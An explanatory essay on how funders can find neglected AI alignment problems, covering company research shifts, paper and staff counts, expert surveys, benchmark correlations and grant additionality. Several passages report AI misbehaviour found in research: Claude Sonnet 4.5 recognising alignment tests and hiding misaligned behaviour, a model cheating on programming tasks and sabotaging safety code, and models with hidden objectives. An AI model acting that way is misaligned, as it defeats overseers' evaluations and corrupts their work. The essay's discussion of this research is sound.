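Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by progress towards fully explaining models. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to rewrite a model's activity as a short list of recognisable features. They expected classifiers built on those features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

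Companies gained another reason to leave some alignment problems alone when researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a useful result with very little understanding of the network. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team then suppressed the internal pattern associated with this recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best version of the pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

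Difficulty and urgency therefore seem to explain more of the change than commercial motives do. Nanda and colleagues urge academics to make the same shift, which would be odd advice if the main reason were a company's need for revenue. A university group with the same beliefs about timing and difficulty would probably have made it too. This evidence is imperfect because employees are giving reasons for decisions their employers presumably like. Still, Anthropic's change of direction doesn't prove that the market has failed here, or that work on full explanation is now the best use of a grant.

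The shift leaves some work undone. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by an OpenAI interpretability researcher, gives two reasons to keep trying to explain models fully. A full explanation could help distinguish a model that is scheming from one that behaves the same way but isn't, and it should carry over better to future systems than fixes that work for unknown reasons. The post also reports progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. In new models that researchers trained to be easier to understand, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that the researcher can think of.

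Another, narrower gap is in checking the tools that companies now rely on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the describing network can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description.

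Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. They also released code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can look for errors without Anthropic's permission. Funding that work would cost little compared with trying to explain a whole network, and independent checks should deserve more trust than the company's own.

### What outsiders are better placed to do

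The usual reply is that companies do plenty of safety research, have the means to do it well, and employ people who want to. They do publish a lot. The page for Anthropic's *Alignment* team lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more safety citations than any of the six universities. Such work can make an area less neglected even if the company did it for commercial reasons.

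Companies also employ people who care about risk, which weakens the claim that companies fund only work whose benefits they can keep. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving to help design Claude's character. In the example above, suppose such people persuade a company that keeps 5% of the value to count each dollar of benefit to others as worth two cents. The company would then spend about $6.9 million instead of $5 million, which still leaves most of the shortfall. Staff who care about risk don't always control the budget either, as OpenAI's superalignment team found when it asked for computing power.

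Companies' control of models and computers is the most serious difficulty for an outside funder, because only the companies can study some of the problems they won't pay to study. Studying whether a chatbot encourages dependence over months of use requires the company's records, which a grant to a university won't provide. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to such data, with legal protection for the companies that supply it. For such problems, a funder may do more good by paying people to negotiate access than by paying for research.

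OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's reasons for contributing to the Alignment Project, says that leading companies are uniquely placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It adds that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Its examples are conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The projects OpenAI is helping to fund cover complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI also wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as systems become more capable.

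This is useful testimony about who can do the work well, but it doesn't show who will pay for it. A company might fund theory that outsiders do better, as OpenAI is doing here on a small scale, or refuse to fund a study that only its own staff could carry out. A funder needs to know both who can do a particular project well and who will pay for it, and OpenAI's list is too broad to establish either.

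A funder can learn somewhat more by asking why a company would leave a problem alone. If a solution wouldn't improve any product, the funder should check that this is likely to stay true for the next few years, given what happened with human feedback. If the payoff is distant, someone needs to judge whether researchers have dropped the problem because it is too hard. Mixtures of agents from different companies are a fairly good candidate by these criteria. No single company has much reason to study them, and outsiders can rent access to several companies' models and run them together, although they won't be able to look inside most of them.

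## Ways to find the neglected problems

A funder can find problems that may be neglected, such as the safety of agents from different companies, by thinking about incentives. But this doesn't show how much work is already under way, and none of the published spending totals breaks alignment down by subproblem. Researchers have therefore used substitutes: papers, expert ratings, headcounts, grant records, benchmark scores and lists of projects that nobody has proposed. Each substitute misses some of the work, but they mostly miss different parts, so it makes sense to use several.

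### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. The study, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched a public database for titles with certain keywords and added papers that the companies linked to on their websites. A language model suggested a category for each paper, and the researchers corrected its suggestions.

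| Approach | Papers | Share | Forecast for company work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stay high |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stay high |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Stay high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stay high |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Grow somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Grow somewhat |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Grow somewhat |
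| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stay low |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Stay low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stay low |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Grow if outsiders show promise |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it. Safety by design means looking for alternatives to today's training methods that would give stronger theoretical reasons to expect safety. Control means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code for hidden flaws.

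Companies don't publish everything, so the team also judged their incentives to work on each approach. They considered a company's reputation, the regulation it faces, and whether the work would make its products more useful. Reputation and regulation give companies little reason to work on multi-agent safety, because it is unclear who is to blame for a joint failure. Research on model organisms could alarm the public, and it may make a company easier to sue for negligence by showing that the company knew how its products could go wrong. Safety by design is unlikely to improve products as long as scaling up existing methods keeps working.

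The first version of the report included 61 papers because a coding error had left out 19 others, almost a quarter of the final total. IAPS finished a corrected version in September 2024. One approach that had appeared to have no papers had at least one. The three areas with the bleakest forecasts were the same in both versions.

The corrected version has gaps too. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post linking to the report, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on interpretability. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. Adding all five papers Conmy listed, two of which are relevant only on a broad definition, would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28%, a small change. Three missing papers would matter much more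 in an area that appears to have none. IAPS's search also missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation among agents.

Paper counts also don't measure quality. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". A count gives the paper that started research on control the same weight as a paper that makes a minor improvement to human feedback.

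Broader counts have different gaps. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It labelled 2,328 of them AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 45 on multi-agent safety, nine on control and five on model organisms. Conferences are evidently slow to cover some new subjects, since a directory of safety research lists 22 papers on control from 2025 alone.

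Following citations avoids the dependence on conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. It then kept about 3,000 that the language model classified with high confidence as being about AI safety. This method can find a paper with an unusual title, but it will miss researchers who work on the same problem in another field and cite that field's literature. Those researchers may be the ones a funder looking for neglected problems most needs to find.

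### How the forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check IAPS's three forecasts of continued neglect, at least roughly.

IAPS's forecast for model organisms was mostly wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. In June OpenAI researchers studied models that had learned bad answers in one narrow subject and then behaved badly in many others. In November Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and went on to sabotage code meant for safety research. IAPS had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work against its incentives, but not that OpenAI would join in. Its incentive analysis also seems to have missed that a company needs a model with a known flaw to test whether its auditing tools work.

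The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better. The 2025 directory has two agendas on the safety of several AIs together, one for theory and one for tools, and DeepMind is the only AI company listed as funding either. DeepMind already had a team on game theory and multiple agents when IAPS made its forecast, and it has done somewhat more since. In December 2025 its researchers published a proposal for keeping markets of interacting agents safe, and in 2026 it helped pay for the outside call on multi-agent safety. OpenAI may also do more after the Hugging Face attack, though mainly for its own agents.

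The forecast was most clearly right about safety by design. In the 2025 directory, the agendas closest to it are funded by philanthropists and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. None of the listed funders is an AI company. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project funds some theory that could eventually help, but researchers outside OpenAI do that work.

Control is also worth checking because IAPS left it off its list of areas likely to stay neglected. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why, since the companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little reason to start. IAPS had expected the companies to become interested if outsiders showed that control was promising. Redwood, a nonprofit that relied on philanthropy, did much of that early work. By 2025 the directory listed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations involved.

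A naive forecast that areas with few papers would stay that way was right about multi-agent safety and safety by design, but wrong about control and model organisms. Considering incentives corrected the forecast for control but not for model organisms. Four areas are too few to show how well the method works, but they suggest that a funder should repeat the exercise every year or so.

### Asking experts

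Experts can rate an area that has no papers yet, and they may know about work that nobody has published. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the categories they knew and gave each area two scores from 1 to 5:

- For importance, they rated their agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
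- For tractability, they rated their agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Each area's "promise" score was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25. Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first with 21.25, from 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Tests for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second with 20.22, and tests for deception, scheming and persuasion came third with 20.19. Multi-agent evaluations came seventh and multi-agent security eighth.

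Small samples make the exact order nearly meaningless. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have come sixth. Two of the published top 15 areas also do not meet the survey's requirement of averaging at least 4 on both questions. The result for detecting hidden abilities, which scored 18.59 and came sixth, is firmer because 16 people rated it.

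The way the team recruited experts probably made the ratings too favorable to the experts' own fields. The team mainly invited researchers whose papers it had used as examples of each area. These researchers know the subject well, but they have usually built their careers on it, and 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The method works worst for the most neglected areas. The team left 29 areas out of the rankings because too few people had rated them, and hardly anyone may study some of them.

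More fundamentally, the survey had no question about how much money each area already gets. Funders need to know this because high scores show only that experts want the work done. The tractability question partly fills the gap, since an extra $10 million should achieve less in an area that is already well funded. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities are underfunded, but their direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. Companies, governments and nonprofits already run such tests.

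Areas with high importance but low tractability may be more useful to examine than those at the top of the ranking. Restricting who can use a model and hardening the interfaces they use scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. Eliciting knowledge that a model has but doesn't output scored 4.25 and 3.25. For security in particular, the obstacle may be the kind of threshold described earlier. A large funder should look at these areas before dismissing them, but a small one can probably skip them.

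### Counting people

A public directory of technical safety research gives rough 2025 staff numbers for many agendas. These are a better guide to spending than paper counts, since salaries are a large part of the cost of most research.

| Agenda | Papers in 2025 | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the components of a network | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 44 | 50–100 |
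| Safeguards that run while people use a model | 6 | over 100 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| AI with quantitative guarantees of safety | 5 | 10–100 |
| Tools for aligning several AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning several AIs | 12 | about 10 |
| A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 6 | 3 |

Counting only papers would make safeguards look neglected. The area has more than 100 staff because companies need filters and monitors for their products, but much of that work doesn't lead to a publication. The mathematical theory of agents has as many papers but only about three people. If the two areas were equally important and tractable, another researcher would be worth about thirty times more in the theory of agents, but their tractability may differ greatly.

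The ranges are wide because nobody has a register of alignment researchers. Control could have half as many people as multi-agent theory or five times as many. Some entries, such as the one for debate (training two AIs to argue opposite sides so that a person can judge), have no estimate. Adding up the staff numbers would also count several people twice, since they appear under both theory and tools for aligning several AIs.

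Counting researchers can also miss differences in cost. A mathematician needs little besides a salary, while someone testing safety training on a large model may need more money for computing than for pay. Three such experimenters could have ten times the budget of three theorists. Where computing is expensive, a funder should ask for budgets as well as staff numbers.

### Comparing money with attention

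Another way to find gaps is to compare the grants an area gets with the papers it produces. A dataset on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, does this for the history of the field. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations, and gives yearly paper counts for 23 research directions.

Its most striking figure is for interpretability, which has about 37 times as many publications as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. This gap probably reflects incomplete records, so it doesn't establish that interpretability is one of the best places for new money. Anthropic pays its interpretability team from its own budget. Philanthropists often support whole organisations or training programmes, and the dataset files much of that under fieldbuilding, which accounts for $326 million of the $764 million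 in itemised grants. Some of that money surely pays for people who work on interpretability.

The dataset's author also warns that the number of events in a period partly reflects how hard they looked, and the search was much more detailed for recent years. The breakdown by direction leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges, which avoids counting the same dollars twice but misses money that nobody has itemised. The author also had to drop "interpretability" on its own as a keyword because it brought in almost all of general machine learning.

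The comparison is more useful for spotting areas that no longer need help. The number of papers on training from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, after companies had made the method standard. When papers increase this much without a matching increase in grants, someone else is evidently funding the work. The conference data show a similar shift for safety as a whole. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, so a funder who looked only at other safety funders' grants would miss most of the work.

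Little funding and few papers together are a stronger sign of neglect than either alone, but they can still mislead. Funding and publications often arrive years apart, and research that seems to have stopped may be continuing under another name. Before deciding that nobody works on a problem, a funder should at least search for it under names other fields might use.

### Testing whether better models solve the problem

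The methods so far estimate how much work an area gets. Funders can also check whether the problem shrinks as models become more capable. If it does, companies will make progress on it whether or not they care about safety, so a grant may add little.

Ren and colleagues (2024) turned this into a calculation in *Safetywashing*. They took many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and put the scores for each test on a common scale. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted average that best captures how the models differ from one another (the first principal component). Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

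The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models, with $d$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose six models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 on a safety benchmark. Two models' ranks each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. If the ranks on a second safety benchmark are 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, the squared differences add up to 32 and the correlation is about 0.09. A company that builds a more capable model can expect a better score on the first benchmark, but not on the second, without doing anything specific about safety.

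More capable models did better on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. The link was much weaker for resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

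A low or negative correlation gives a funder reason to look more closely at a problem, but there are some important objections to going further than that.

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't show what caused the scores to improve. The companies that build the most capable models also tend to spend the most on safety training, so safety scores can rise with capability because of that spending. To separate the effects of capability and safety training, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes with the same safety training. Many of the models also come from a few families, so a few dozen of them provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

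The direction of a trend also doesn't show how far it will go. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests is better than one that does so once in a hundred, but with a million users it still fails very often. Later work at Anthropic, which O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example of useful forecasting, tries to predict how often models will fail once they are widely used.

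The most serious weakness of the calculation is that a benchmark may stop measuring what it is supposed to, as Anthropic's alignment tests did once Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better at recognising them. This would have appeared in the calculation as safety improving with capability, and a funder who relied on it would have dropped the problem just as it was becoming harder to see. The calculation therefore works best for problems where a model gains nothing by noticing that it is being tested, and is especially unsuitable for deception.

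### Asking what nobody proposes

Funders know which subjects people send them proposals on and which they don't, information that isn't in any database. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), a post on behalf of Coefficient Giving, estimates that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them. It says this is mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for them. Its examples include policy work in important countries that have had little attention, and projects to develop better model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave.

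In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that lists initiatives it would like to fund. Each idea has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have bodies such as accident investigators and independent auditors. Coefficient is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days, because it considers people scarcer than money.

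Coefficient sometimes looks for a founder before there is any proposal. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes identifying a gap, recruiting someone strong enough to fill it, and then helping them start quickly. Its examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and better ways to monitor the reasoning that models write down. This takes much more staff time than judging applications.

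Researchers may already be studying a problem for which a funder lacks proposals. The 2025 directory lists 17 papers on monitoring written reasoning, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 11 on model specifications, with Anthropic and OpenAI as major funders of their own work. In both cases, Coefficient appears to lack an independent organisation that would develop the work and push for its use. Such an organisation could be very good to fund, but a funder of basic research would be wrong to conclude that nobody is studying these problems.

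People also send a funder the proposals they think it wants. If Coefficient Giving has rarely supported a subject, researchers may not spend weeks writing an application on it, and the lack of applications will then look like a lack of interest. A public list encourages applications on the ideas it includes but perhaps discourages others, even though Coefficient Giving invites other ideas and describes its list as far from comprehensive. The list also reflects the judgement of one funder's staff, so someone with different views should ask other people what is missing.

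When a funder receives no proposals on a problem, the simplest explanation may be that nobody knows how to start. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders that they will have to make progress with little feedback, since a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that its work is succeeding. Before recruiting a founder, it is worth paying a few researchers for a month or two to find out whether a workable plan exists.

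### Combining the methods

The safety of agents from different companies is a useful problem for combining these methods, and it is already a fairly good candidate based on incentives alone. The costs below are rough assumptions, so the result is only a first estimate.

1. Define the problem by the work one would pay for. Here, that means running agents from several companies together, measuring failures such as collusion or the spread of mistakes, and testing ways to prevent them. It excludes most of the research on a single company's agents.

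2. Estimate the current effort. The directory's two agendas on aligning several AIs have 20 to 25 people between them, before allowing for anyone counted twice. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads and computing, that comes to $6 million to $7.5 million. The estimate is generous for this problem, since some of those people work on other multi-agent questions.

3. Look for hidden work and money on the way. DeepMind's multi-agent team is the obvious group to ask. If the teams that win money in the 2026 multi-agent call spend the full $10 million over two years, total spending will rise to between $11 million and $12.5 million a year. With logarithmic returns, that lowers the value of the next dollar by around two fifths.

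4. Compare the problem with a better-funded one. The two large interpretability agendas in the table have 150 to 300 people, or $45 million to $90 million a year at the same cost per person. That is about four to eight times as much as multi-agent safety will get after the call.

5. Check importance and tractability with experts. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, three multi-agent areas scored 4.43 to 4.57 for importance and 3.86 to 4.14 for tractability. The nearest interpretability area, on checking and applying its methods, scored 4.38 and 4.00. Only seven or eight people rated each area, and most of them probably worked on it. Still, the scores give no reason to think that interpretability is several times more valuable.

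6. Test whether better models will solve the problem. A small team could give the same shared tasks to groups of weaker and stronger models and see whether the failures become rarer. More capable agents might make fewer mistakes but also be better at colluding, so the team should measure the two separately.

7. Find out what people have proposed. The funders of the 2026 call know how many good applications they had to reject.

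On these figures, an extra dollar does perhaps four to eight times as much good in multi-agent safety as in interpretability. This gap is much smaller than the hundredfold one 80,000 Hours wants before it feels confident in a ranking, and most of it could disappear if OpenAI or DeepMind has a few dozen researchers doing unpublished work on multi-agent safety. It is still large enough to justify spending about $100,000 on the sixth step, which would also produce a measurement that other researchers could use.

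The results of the seventh step should then determine what kind of larger grant to make. If the call's funders turned away good proposals for lack of money, another funder could support those teams within weeks. If they struggled to find ten worth funding, a second call would mostly attract weaker versions of the same applications. The money would then do more good paying researchers from game theory or computer security to move into the field.

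## Whether money changes what researchers work on

Paying game theorists or security researchers to study AI agents helps only if they do work they wouldn't have done otherwise. A grant's additionality is the research that would not have happened without it. A grant that pays for ten good papers has no additionality if the team had already planned those papers and had another way to pay for them.

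Additionality leaks away in three ways:

- Some of the work would have happened anyway. Reviewers often want so much preliminary evidence that a project is well under way before it wins money. One scientist in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* complains that "you practically have to have half the grant done" by then.
- Other funders may withdraw. In 2004 the US government cut the defence agency DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave growing corporate funding as one reason.
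- Researchers may relabel, which means describing work already under way in a funder's terms in order to win its money. A related trick, which some researchers admit to in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, is to win a large grant for a popular topic and spend part of it on the research they actually care about.

Relabelling is the hardest of these to catch, because the funder's own records will show a portfolio full of relevant projects.

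### A $10 million call

Here is an illustrative sum for a targeted call on a neglected subproblem. The percentages are invented.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Size of the call | 10 |
| Work that the winners had already planned, some of it relabelled (60%) | −6 |
| New work on the subproblem | 4 |
| Value lost because half of the new work comes from people leaving other alignment research, which is worth half as much per dollar (2 × 0.5) | −1 |
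| Net gain | 3 |

The call therefore buys $3 million of research for $10 million. If another funder responds by moving $1 million from this subproblem to other alignment research, the gain falls by another $0.5 million. But counting the $6 million as a complete loss may be too harsh. If the winners no longer need the grants that would have paid for their planned work, those grants can go to somebody else.

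A leaky call can still be a good use of money. By the rough figures in the multi-agent example, a dollar spent on multi-agent work does four to eight times as much good as a dollar spent on interpretability. If the people who move come from interpretability, the loss is only $0.25 million to $0.5 million, and each dollar of the call does as much good as $1.40 to $3 of interpretability research. That is a modest advantage over an interpretability grant with no leaks, though real interpretability grants also leak.

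### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on how much money it takes to get researchers to change direction comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants choose their own topic and enter broad, open competitions. The NIH also issues targeted calls, each with dedicated funding for a specific topic. Staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the NIH has no active grants.

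*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses the calls to test how much scientists will change their research for money. Any scientist can see the calls, and the open competitions are always available instead, so someone who applies to a call far from their past work presumably thinks the money is worth the trouble of switching topics. Myers paired roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the calls. Of the roughly 20 million scientist-call pairs, about one in 1,800 led to an application.

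To measure a change of direction, Myers used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It scores the similarity of two documents $a$ and $b$ as

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}$$

where $f_j$ is how common topic $j$ is across all documents and $\lambda_{j,x}$ depends on how often the topic comes up in document $x$. Two documents score highly if both keep returning to the same rare topics. All else equal, a shared topic that appears in one paper in a thousand counts ten times as much as one that appears in one paper in a hundred.

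Myers compared each call's objectives with each scientist's earlier papers to see how far the scientist would have to shift their research to apply. For those who applied, Myers also compared the proposal with the earlier papers to see how far their research did shift. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changes with the money on offer and with the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier papers. Dividing one effect by the other gives the amount of money that makes up for a given loss of similarity.

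More funding attracts more rivals, which makes money look less attractive than it is. To correct for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how much competition each applicant expected, and included that in the calculation. This raised the estimated effect of money by roughly 70% to 90%, but similarity still mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

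Myers found that getting a scientist to switch to a project one standard deviation less similar to their current work requires about four times the expected funding. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the figure is an extra $1 million a year. A standard deviation is a small move, and an outsider would call all the projects in Myers's example virology. A scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next work on a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, or a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses, each roughly one standard deviation further away than the last.

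The NIH paid far less than that. Its targeted awards were about 9% larger in the first year than open awards in the same area, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Applicants' chances of winning were no better either, at 47% for targeted calls and 50% for open competitions. At those prices, the calls mostly attracted people who were already close to the topic. But Myers also estimated how much grantees published, and concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it.

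Moving people into alignment could be cheaper. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a game theorist needs little new equipment to study AI agents. Myers's estimates also describe established scientists, and a doctoral student choosing a first topic has much less to give up. But expertise and taste also keep people in their fields, and they probably matter as much in mathematics as in virology. Funders therefore have reason to doubt that a standard-sized grant will turn a specialist in auctions into an alignment researcher.

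Because the comparison is in expected funding, a funder can also offer better odds instead of larger awards. A 40% chance of winning $125,000 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of winning $500,000, although applicants who dislike risk, or who need a minimum sum to hire anyone, won't treat the two as exactly equal. Asking for short proposals first, and inviting full ones only from people with a good chance, would make a small call more attractive at little cost.

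### What applicants do afterwards

Myers's main result concerns who applies, but additionality depends more on what applicants go on to do. The most useful later study of this is Mancuso and Broström's *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), which examined targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), gives the sample as 21 calls between 2011 and 2018. Mancuso and Broström measured how close each scientist's publications were to the text of the call, before and after it, and compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied.

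Applicants moved their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. But winners moved no faster than the applicants the foundation rejected, and differences in how much the two groups published afterwards do not explain this.

The result has two possible explanations. Writing a proposal may change people's research by giving them new ideas and collaborators, and rejected applicants may then find money elsewhere or do a cheaper version of the project. In that case, the call greatly changes what people work on, even though the awards add little to that effect. Or the applicants may have been moving in that direction already, in which case the call changed almost nothing. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. A funder could separate them by randomly choosing which of a group of equally suitable researchers to invite, then comparing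 what the invited and uninvited researchers publish.

Other studies find some movement towards funded topics, but they don't compare grant winners with rejected applicants. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared American energy researchers who won grants with similar researchers who did not. The winners' publications moved closer to the grant topic, most of all under ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists from other fields. Winners of general National Science Foundation calls moved less. The Swedish result suggests caution, since some of that movement might also have appeared among rejected ARPA-E applicants. Still, the difference between programmes suggests that funders who want to attract newcomers should design calls for them.

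The movement may also be temporary or limited to the grant itself. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients. Those funded to work on topics the funder chose changed direction more than those who proposed their own, but both groups tended to return towards their earlier work after the grant ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence in Norway and Switzerland that targeted grants caused larger shifts than open ones across a researcher's whole output, although papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus. The simplest explanation is that researchers do the work they promised and otherwise continue as before.

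Funders could respond by funding researchers already in the area instead of newcomers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) supports this, because teams that leave familiar topics may do less influential research. This is reasonable if the existing researchers are short of money. Someone who already studies groups of agents could use a grant to hire two more people, which would add research without changing direction. But if they already have all the money they can use, a grant will mostly pay for work they had planned. In an area with 20 to 25 people, a funder can ask each of them what they would do with another $300,000.

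Dugoua (2025) points out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that economic models of energy research often assume a fixed supply of scientists. In these models, a subsidy for clean energy can only take people from other work. If alignment worked like this, a funder would want to recruit from outside the field. In the calculation above, half of the new work came from people leaving other alignment research. If all of it came from people who had been designing auctions, alignment would lose no existing work and the net gain would be $4 million, though the newcomers would probably be slower at first.

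### Relabelling and the nanotechnology case

A few studies have measured relabelling fairly directly. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH health programmes and found that strategic funding changed how researchers described their projects more than it changed their later publications.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) studied economists' papers after the US government banned certain words from federal grant documents. Economists with more exposure to federal funding used the banned environmental words less, even though the ban didn't apply to those papers, but they apparently kept working on the same topic. The estimates are imprecise, but if researchers change their vocabulary this readily to avoid trouble, they will probably also do so for money.

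The most famous accusation of relabelling concerns nanotechnology. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might eventually arrange matter atom by atom. Eric Drexler, while a student at MIT, later turned this idea into a programme for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build complex products by positioning each atom. He popularised the word "nanotechnology" for it.

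In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million a year. Congress provided $422 million, and by 2005 the yearly total was over $1 billion. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil (2005) describe how they promoted the initiative inside the White House. They argued, among other things, that the money would revive physics, chemistry, materials science and engineering, which had fallen behind biomedical research in federal budgets. About two thirds of the initiative's funding went to university researchers.

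In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler argues that existing fields took the name "nanotechnology" and the money. Once the word covered any technology with nanoscale features, specialists could attach it to unrelated research. Drexler says the leaders of this coalition of fields then worried that fears about molecular manufacturing would threaten their funding, so they tried to narrow the definition again to exclude it. In 2003, Christine Peterson, then president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, complained in Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" had removed even a feasibility study from the bill that Congress passed.

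Decent evidence suggests that Drexler's programme got little federal research money. An article in The New Atlantis says that none went to it, or to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006. The Foresight Institute claims only that the large majority of the money went to work with other aims.

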